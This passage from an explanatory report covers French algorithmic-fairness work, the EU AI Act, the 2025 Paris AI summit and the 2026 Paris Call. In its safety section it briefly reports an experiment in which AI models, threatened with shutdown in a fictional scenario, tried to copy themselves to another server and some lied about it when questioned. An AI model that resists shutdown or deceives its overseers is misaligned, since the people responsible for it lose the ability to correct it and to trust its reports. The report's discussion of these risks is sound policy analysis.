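n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,100

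The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the two rates vary by luck, and the last term is the square of the gap. Everyone counted must lack the trait the algorithm predicts, because only those people can be false positives.

A sample of 3,000 is large enough to compare men with women, provided that about three quarters of the people in it lack the trait. But a group that makes up 2% of the sample has only 60 members. Comparing a small group with everybody else takes fewer people from the small group, about 540, but that would still require a sample of 27,000. With 60, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 15 percentage points or more.

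Sampling 20% of users instead works for a bank with 500,000 customers, which would have 2,000 people from the small group, but not for a small firm. A company also can't just recruit more members of a rare group, because it would first have to find out who they are. And if it ran one test for each of the 25 attributes, it should expect about one false alarm even if the algorithm treated everyone alike.

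Public test databases, another of the eight proposals, would help with some of this. The report's model was the American standards institute NIST, which had evaluated 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. NIST found false positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for people from Africa and East Asia, though an algorithm developed in China did not have higher rates for East Asian faces. France had no face database representative of its own population, and the report suggested that its national testing laboratory, the LNE, could take on the work. A shared database suits face recognition because the task is much the same everywhere, but it would be less useful for testing a hiring algorithm, whose errors depend on who applies to a particular employer.

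### Two measures the report rejected

Institut Montaigne called two measures it decided against "non-proposals". One was a general law on algorithmic bias, which it opposed for two reasons. First, there were few established cases in France or the rest of Europe, and those few involved American companies. Lawmakers would be regulating a problem they had not had time to observe. Second, algorithms have too many uses for one rule to fit them all, since fairness means different things in a self-driving car, a course of chemotherapy and a targeted advert.

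The first reason is weak by the report's own account, because if French organisations can hardly collect the data needed to detect discrimination, a shortage of proven cases does not show that discrimination is rare. A later case supports this. In 2025 the French equality watchdog found that Facebook's distribution of job adverts treated users differently according to sex. According to The European's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*, campaigners had shown that nine in ten people who saw adverts for mechanics were men, and nine in ten who saw adverts for preschool teachers were women. But the watchdog reached its finding without a special law on algorithms, which supports the report's view that existing discrimination law already covers them.

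The second reason has held up better. ACPR (2026), a discussion paper from France's banking and insurance supervisor, offers reference points for choosing fairness measures and thresholds but concludes that these choices cannot be entirely standardised. In 2020 Institut Montaigne worried that this supervisor might prefer biased but accurate algorithms, because financial stability depends on assessing risk correctly, but the supervisor has since at least taken up the subject of fairness.

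The report also rejected having the state check all algorithms for bias, citing the CNIL's experience with personal data. The CNIL had 210 staff and a budget of €18 million, while 80,000 organisations had to appoint a data protection officer. It carried out 310 checks in 2018, and at that rate it would need about 258 years to visit each organisation once. This is a good argument against inspecting every algorithm in advance, but the state could still enforce a general law through complaints and spot checks, as it does with the ban on discrimination.

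The French Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, published a report with the CNIL about two months later (Défenseur des droits, 2020). The Defender shared Institut Montaigne's concern about biased and unrepresentative data, and also wanted training and more research on measuring bias. But it called for stronger legal duties of information, transparency and explainability, while Institut Montaigne mostly relied on good practice and existing law. People who bring complaints to the Defender can do little with a test that the company has run on itself.

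Institut Montaigne has since become more favourable to state evaluation. *L'urgence d'un espace de compétences et de recours sur l'IA* (2024) called for a French AI authority to assess the performance and risks of the most advanced systems, a much narrower task than checking every algorithm.

### High-impact algorithms and outside audits

The report recommended stricter treatment of "high-impact" algorithms, meaning those that can deny people essential services such as a bank account or a job, endanger their safety, or restrict their fundamental rights. It said organisations using them should disclose the data used to train them and the goal they were designed to meet. The rapporteurs considered publishing the code less important because they thought most bias came from data and goals.

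The report also suggested that people should be able to appeal, and that the company should then have to prove it had not discriminated. This depends on active fairness, since a company that holds no protected data has little evidence to offer. Because an appeal is of little use after a car crash, the report suggested that self-driving cars use a second algorithm to check the first and alert the driver when the two disagreed.

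Voluntary labels would give buyers some assurance. The rapporteurs thought it unrealistic to certify an algorithm as free of bias, but a label could cover the quality of the data or the company's procedures. They also described how auditors might test an algorithm, by creating artificial people identical to real ones except in sex and checking whether it treats them differently. An algorithm that never receives a person's sex will always pass this test, even if it infers sex from purchases or the colour of a car, because those details stay the same. The test therefore misses the problem that active fairness was supposed to solve.

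For the most sensitive cases, the report recommended third-party audits, either by firms like those that audit company accounts or by the state. A single audit soon goes out of date because algorithms keep changing, so the auditor might collect test results or data continuously through a secure connection. Financial auditors work to common standards, but each company could still choose its own definition of fairness, so an auditor of algorithms could confirm little more than that the company had met its own definition.

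### What the Mon Compte Formation study tested

The foundation's work on Mon Compte Formation, the state's search engine for vocational training, was a chance to try these ideas on a French public system. The Caisse des Dépôts runs the platform, and three of its researchers, Bertrand, Drouhet and Fall, published a study of it in December 2020, *Les enjeux de la neutralité du moteur de recherche*. They drew on the 2019 study's idea that an algorithm should be neutral, loyal and fair. They do not mention the foundation, so a connection with the foundation's project is likely but not certain.

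The study concerned fairness between training providers. Some providers had flooded the catalogue with near-identical courses to fill the top of the results. To test whether the search engine favoured any provider, Bertrand and colleagues ran 254 search terms for six randomly chosen users in both Paris and Biarritz, for a total of 3,048 searches. They shuffled each list of results 100 times and compared each provider's average position in the real list with its average position in the shuffled ones. If the courses were equally relevant and the engine was neutral, the two averages should be about the same.

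They built two indicators, for which zero means perfect neutrality. The first averaged 8.8 across all searches, with 13.3 for computing courses and 6.5 for sales. A search for "English" from Biarritz scored 4.5, while one for a very specific English course scored 16.5. The popular "English" search did better partly because the team had already worked on it. None of the most frequent searches was among the least neutral. However, the second indicator sometimes gave a different ranking. Computing time also limited the test to six users, which made both indicators less precise.

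Bertrand and colleagues admitted they could not say what score would be acceptable for a public service. A month later, Caisse des Dépôts' press release *Choix des formations* (2021) described the scores for the most frequent searches as "satisfactory" (*satisfaisants*) without giving a threshold.

The study did not test whether the engine treated women and men, or people of different origins, differently. Bertrand and colleagues wrote that results should not discriminate by protected attributes, but their indicators compare only providers. Dares' *Equité dans les recommandations d'emploi* presents other French research, with Pôle emploi, the public employment service, on differences between the jobs recommended to men and to women. In February 2025 Télécom Paris and the Caisse des Dépôts were hiring a researcher to measure several kinds of bias in a recommendation system already in use,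 from the point of view of users as well as suppliers, according to the job notice (Télécom Paris, 2025).

### What became law

The foundation and Institut Montaigne also set up a task force on how third-party audits might fit into the EU's planned AI Act. The Fondation Abeona reports no conclusions from it. Institut Montaigne separately applied the 2020 report to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law came closer to the report's recommendations on audits, since it requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the providers of most high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, assess their own products. Berendt (2024) examined both laws and identified a gap in the AI Act, which gives researchers and civil society no access to the data and models they would need to run their own audits.

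The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a cross-sector law of the kind Institut Montaigne had thought premature, but it places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, as the report had recommended. Article 10(5) also applies the central idea of active fairness by letting providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so companies may use them under ordinary data protection rules.

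The Act's safeguards differ from those in the 2020 report. The Act does not limit sample size, which avoids the statistical problem with small groups. But a provider may use the data only if synthetic or anonymous data would not suffice. It must also restrict access, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It may not pass the data to other parties, so it is hard to see how an outside auditor could repeat the tests. It is also unclear how a French court would reconcile European permission to process data on ethnic origin with the 2007 decision.

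There is no evidence that the 2020 report influenced Article 10(5). The task force interviewed an official from the European Commission, but researchers, including Corbett-Davies and Goel, were familiar with the idea well before the Commission drafted the Act.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in its digital omnibus package. One would extend the permission in Article 10(5) to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that build them, and to systems that are not high-risk. That would bring it closer to active fairness, which Institut Montaigne had intended for any algorithm whose nature justified collecting the data. Another would postpone the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both changes needed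 the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

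## Inclusion in AI governance and its debt to the fairness work

While the EU was finishing the AI Act, Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion were co-chairing the French government's AI Commission. The Commission delivered its report, *AI: our ambition for France*, to President Emmanuel Macron in March 2024. The report was meant to update the Villani report after the arrival of ChatGPT. That July, Bouverot told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that the Commission wanted France to continue and expand the research funding and AI clusters that Villani had recommended. She was still finishing a report when one of Macron's aides phoned to offer her the unpaid post of envoy for the Paris summit.

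### What Bouverot means by inclusion

Bouverot uses the word "inclusive" loosely, and her meaning has shifted since 2023. That December, in Fondation Abeona's *Création de l'Institut IA et Société* (2023), she called for an open public debate on AI that would draw on research and involve all of society. The announcement describes this approach as "responsible" and does not use the word "inclusive".

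By July 2024 she was talking mainly about countries. She told the podcast that the summit should not be "a conversation for the happy few". People in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe needed to hear that they could take part in AI, she said, and the summit would help them get computing power, data and practical training.

Bouverot (2025), in *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, added the question of power. She did not want "a handful of tech giants" to lead the whole AI revolution, and wrote that every country should have access to "sovereign and secure AI". In a speech in New Delhi a year later, she said that AI was a global transformation and "must be shaped by all" (Digital Watch, *Building Trusted AI at Scale*, 2026).

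Inclusion in this sense is about who has AI and who decides about it, while fairness is about whether a system treats people equally. One is possible without the other. In New Delhi, Bouverot praised an Indian application that listens to a cough through a smartphone for early signs of tuberculosis. Suppose a foreign company sells a similar tool to the health ministry of a poor country, and it misses 10% of cases among men and 10% among women. By that measure the tool is fair. But the ministry cannot inspect or adapt it, the company can raise the price or withdraw it, and the country had no part in writing the rules the company follows.

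Suppose the country builds its own tool, with local researchers, public computers and open data, and a citizens' assembly sets the conditions for its use. This would be inclusive in every sense Bouverot has given the word. But if most of the recorded coughs came from men, the tool might miss 10% of tuberculosis cases among men and 25% among women. The assembly might not think to ask for a test that compares the tool's accuracy for men and women. If it did, that would support Gentelet's practical argument for participation.

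### The Paris statement and Current AI

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. According to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), Macron and Bouverot opened the summit by stressing inclusivity and consensus. Sixty countries signed the summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, including India, Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa and China.

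The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, criticised European regulation and said his country would go its own way. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Faisal Lalani, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, thought Britain more likely feared losing American cooperation with its AI institutes.

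The statement set priorities but created no legal duties. It called for wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and better coordination of international rules. It also said AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". These aims relate to the foundation's earlier work in quite different ways.

**Access for poorer countries** has the least to do with the fairness work. The Fondation Abeona had worked mostly in France and Quebec, and its free online course was for the French public. The summit's main practical response was Current AI, a new foundation to pay for open data and tools that private investors would not fund. Current AI was also to support training and smaller models outside the few countries that dominate AI. Before the launch, Bouverot expected partner governments to provide half the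 money, and industry and philanthropy a quarter each. Her years at the GSMA, a job she has described as partly diplomacy, are a closer precedent.

Languages and data are much closer to the fairness work. A model trained on little text in a language will probably serve its speakers badly, which is the same problem of missing data as in the 2019 study. Current AI is supposed to help create those data, which is a better remedy than reweighting when almost no data exist. In New Delhi, Current AI launched an open hardware tool for translation with Bhashini, India's public language programme. But Bouverot presented this as a matter of cultural representation and did not mention error rates.

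Inclusion in AI governance can mean giving a say to governments or to the people whom AI affects. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was referring to governments when he told the summit that AI's power lay "in the hands of a few" and risked widening the gap between rich and poor countries (UN Geneva, 2025). Gentelet's work at the ENS chair concerned affected people, including groups whom their own governments had ignored. A country can take part in an international summit without giving those groups any say at home.

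Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives* describes the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI as an effort to connect citizens' deliberations with decisions about AI. Missions Publiques, which had worked with the AI and Society Institute on its citizens' convention, started the coalition with a laboratory at Stanford. The coalition is close to Gentelet's idea, but it cannot make governments follow the discussions it organises.

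Participants were less satisfied with the result. Lalani credited the summit with including poorer countries, but wanted them to have proportional representation in global governance. Nicolás Grossman, who directs an index of responsible AI at the same centre, thought the summit had missed the chance to address the deep inequalities to which AI contributes. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* welcomes Current AI but regrets that the summit did not put human rights, or the people AI has harmed, at its centre. The digital rights group also wanted Current AI to give priority to issues affecting marginalised people, the point on which the summit's idea of inclusion differed most from the chair's.

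The 2019 study and the 2020 report examined whether a hiring algorithm chose fairly between applicants. As envoy, Bouverot was concerned instead with what happens to people who already have jobs. She told the podcast that about 80% of jobs would change, and recommended negotiating with unions, as Germany does, to get "better jobs and not just productivity". Work was not a new subject for her, since it was already one of the AI and Society Institute's research areas.

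The summit's work on the environment is visibly linked to the chair, but the timing makes it hard to tell which influenced the other. Crawford was already writing about the subject in 2019, but the partners announced Luccioni's appointment only 13 days before the summit, so the summit may have influenced that choice as much as the chair influenced the summit. At the summit, France launched a coalition for sustainable AI, which was to standardise measurements and encourage efficient hardware and software through rankings and possibly prizes. Luccioni hoped it would make companies more open, since many did not reveal how long they trained their models.

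### How much the fairness work explains

The foundation's stated aim changed over time. When Télécom Paris presented the 2019 study, it said the foundation aimed to encourage reflection on equity in AI. In September 2020, when Gentelet's appointment was announced, Obvia still described the foundation as sponsoring research "to promote equity and fairness". By December 2024, the founders were promising "a sustainable and inclusive digital transition" in Fondation Abeona's *Championing Responsible AI*.

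The new wording therefore appeared during those four years. If it came after early 2024, when Bouverot became envoy, the foundation may have borrowed it from the summit. The December 2023 announcement does not include the word "inclusive", which is consistent with a late change but does not prove it. The Fondation Abeona still used the older language in July 2026, when the phrase "equity in artificial intelligence" appeared on its research page.

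The 2020 agreement for the chair had already placed its work under "equity, diversity and inclusion", a standard phrase in Canadian universities that came with the Quebec partner. In that phrase, "inclusion" refers mainly to people within a society or an institution, while Bouverot later used "inclusive" mainly about countries.

Some people from the foundation's network also worked on the summit. Martin Tisné sat on the steering committee of the AI and Society Institute in 2023 and then became the summit's envoy for public-interest AI, work that led to Current AI. In October 2025 he moderated a panel on the subject at which Bouverot spoke, according to Context's *Q&A*. His involvement shows that the foundation's network was useful to the summit, but he had worked on AI before he joined the institute and could have brought his ideas from elsewhere.

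The 2020 Institut Montaigne report has two further parallels with Bouverot's later statements. It weighed regulation against the danger of falling behind the United States and China, and it likened some fears of machines taking control to science fiction. In 2025 Bouverot wrote that Europe must not hold back AI "through excessive caution", and she described the mood around the first AI summit, in Britain, as "a bit of a science fiction moment". That October she told l'Opinion's *Les 100 qui font l'IA en Europe* (2025) that fear of falling behind in technology was a growing motivation in Europe. Both attitudes were common among French policymakers and business leaders, so we can learn little about the foundation from them.

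Asked on the podcast how governments test AI models, Bouverot compared the process to testing medicines, as the 2020 report had done. People do not always understand how a medicine works, she said, but they want to make sure that it does what it should. She also wanted most test results to be public, and separate procedures for uses such as aviation. The call for separate procedures is close to the report's case against a single law for all algorithms. Others have also made the comparison with medicine, but Bouverot was repeating an argument from a task force that she had chaired. The argument is about testing and has little to do with inclusion.

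Later in the same interview, the host asked Bouverot how much time she spent worrying about bias. She replied that bias was an issue in the real world too, mentioned how few women work in AI, and said she wanted the photographs from Paris to be more balanced. Her first point recalls the 2019 article that launched the task force, which also started from human prejudice. But she did not mention the foundation, the study or the report, even though the question was about their subject. It was the last question of a short interview, so the omission may not mean much.

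She does not draw the connection in her 2025 article or her New Delhi speech either. The article presents the summit as a continuation of the French AI Commission's work, and in the speech she mentioned her position at ENS but not the chair her foundation pays for there. The Paris Peace Forum's biography of her lists the foundation beside the Commission and the GSMA without further explanation. Her work at the foundation reportedly helped her become co-chair of the Commission, which would make it important to her career whether or not it shaped her ideas.

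The summit's emphasis on inclusion also has other explanations. A host wants as many countries as possible to attend and sign, and Bouverot was meeting officials from Nigeria, South Korea, the Netherlands and India at the UN months beforehand. Most of them could support wider access to AI. Guterres made much the same case without any connection to the foundation.

France also had its own interests. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* calls the future of AI an issue of politics and sovereignty. An analysis by Tech Policy Press treats the broader agenda as a deliberate attempt to assert France's position and strengthen its independence. Bouverot's article supports this reading, as she promotes France's 700 AI start-ups, calls for simpler European rules and says the summit will announce new investments. French companies can sell to countries that want alternatives to a few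 American companies.

The foundation probably gave Bouverot useful contacts and some of her ideas about testing, and it may have made her more receptive to concerns about language and public participation. But the summit's inclusion agenda would probably have looked much the same without it. Macron's aims and the needs of diplomacy account for the emphasis on countries, the part that the fairness work explains least.

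### The dispute over safety

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons or future systems escaping human control. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify and manage serious risks from their models. In Paris, safety became one of five themes, alongside public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The sessions ran in parallel.

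Bouverot told the podcast that the word "safety" tended to focus attention on risks and could stop people from being "on the front foot". "Action" was meant to signal concrete results after two summits of voluntary promises. Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment (2024) was more critical, writing that France had "deprioritized those risks" to promote its own vision of AI governance.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said people concerned with safety thought France had downgraded it. He thought France seemed to be trying to charge ahead without putting obligations on companies. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, compared the event to a French industry fair. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, fully supported the aim of spreading AI's benefits. He argued that losing control of AI would be so serious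 that governments should take precautions before scientists agreed on how likely it was.

Bouverot replied that France was "broadening the conversation" and could not solve everything. She wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. She thought AI companies had already made plenty of commitments, and that the next step was to make these compatible with one another and with regulation. On the podcast she had also proposed replacing voluntary promises with technical standards and having companies publish how well they met them. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that Paris produced no new pledges, because pledges have little value unless someone checks whether companies keep them.

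Her answer on loss of control was weaker. The Paris agenda did not mention it, and she said, "There's no evidence of that risk today." But in December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had described an experiment in which leading models, threatened with shutdown in a fictional scenario, tried to copy themselves to another server. Some lied about it when questioned. The attempts failed and the scenario was artificial, so the experiment did not show that a system in ordinary use would escape. It was still some evidence of the risk, and Bengio thought scientists could no longer dismiss the possibility as science fiction.

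Waiting for consensus also works badly when the risk is that people will lose the ability to correct a system, because the clearest evidence may come too late to be useful. With hiring software, by contrast, a regulator can compare thousands of decisions, find the discrimination and order the company to correct it.

But researchers who study present harms had reasons to welcome the change. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had been at Bletchley Park, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, who works on AI ethics at Hugging Face, said existential risk had drawn attention away from other concerns. Algorithmic bias was one of the harms researchers felt Bletchley had neglected. The Paris summit had a wider agenda, but bias was not one of its five themes.

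Inclusion and safety could be compatible. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested helping poorer countries get access to AI in return for a commitment to use it safely. He also wanted someone to check whether companies kept the promises they had made in Seoul.

Bouverot has since spoken about safety mainly in connection with children. In October 2025 she warned that AI could worsen the effects of social media on self-esteem and suicide. In New Delhi she called for stronger age checks and action against cyberbullying, and did not mention loss of control over AI.

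### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November 2026, mainly about severe risks. It produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which France was asking others to sign. The declaration covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers risks from increasingly autonomous or misaligned models, "including loss of control", a possibility the 2025 agenda had left out.

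The signatories make three main commitments. They will develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Companies will follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Governments, researchers and developers will share warnings about serious incidents, with protected channels for whistleblowers.

Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to decide when to do so. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. It contains no shared limits on acceptable risk.

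The number of signatories depends on the list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society signatories, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new signatures, which probably explains the extra governments.

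Britain signed the Paris Call after refusing the 2025 statement, while China signed the 2025 statement but not the Paris Call. The United States signed neither, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Far fewer governments signed it than the 2025 statement, but it places greater demands on the companies that build the models, several of which signed it.

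The declaration says little about inclusion. The signatories want AI to be "widely available to all" and evaluation results to be accessible to countries in different regions. The declaration does not mention bias, discrimination, languages, jobs or energy use. Its closest link to the foundation's work is independent evaluation. Unlike the 2020 report, it refers to standards that public authorities recognise, so an outside evaluator could check against something firmer than a company's own definition.

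The declaration does not mention Bouverot, and its lists of signatories do not name any officials who might have prepared it. It is not known whether she played any part in it or what she thought of it. Macron said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security", but this is not evidence that Bouverot, his envoy, had changed her mind about loss of control.
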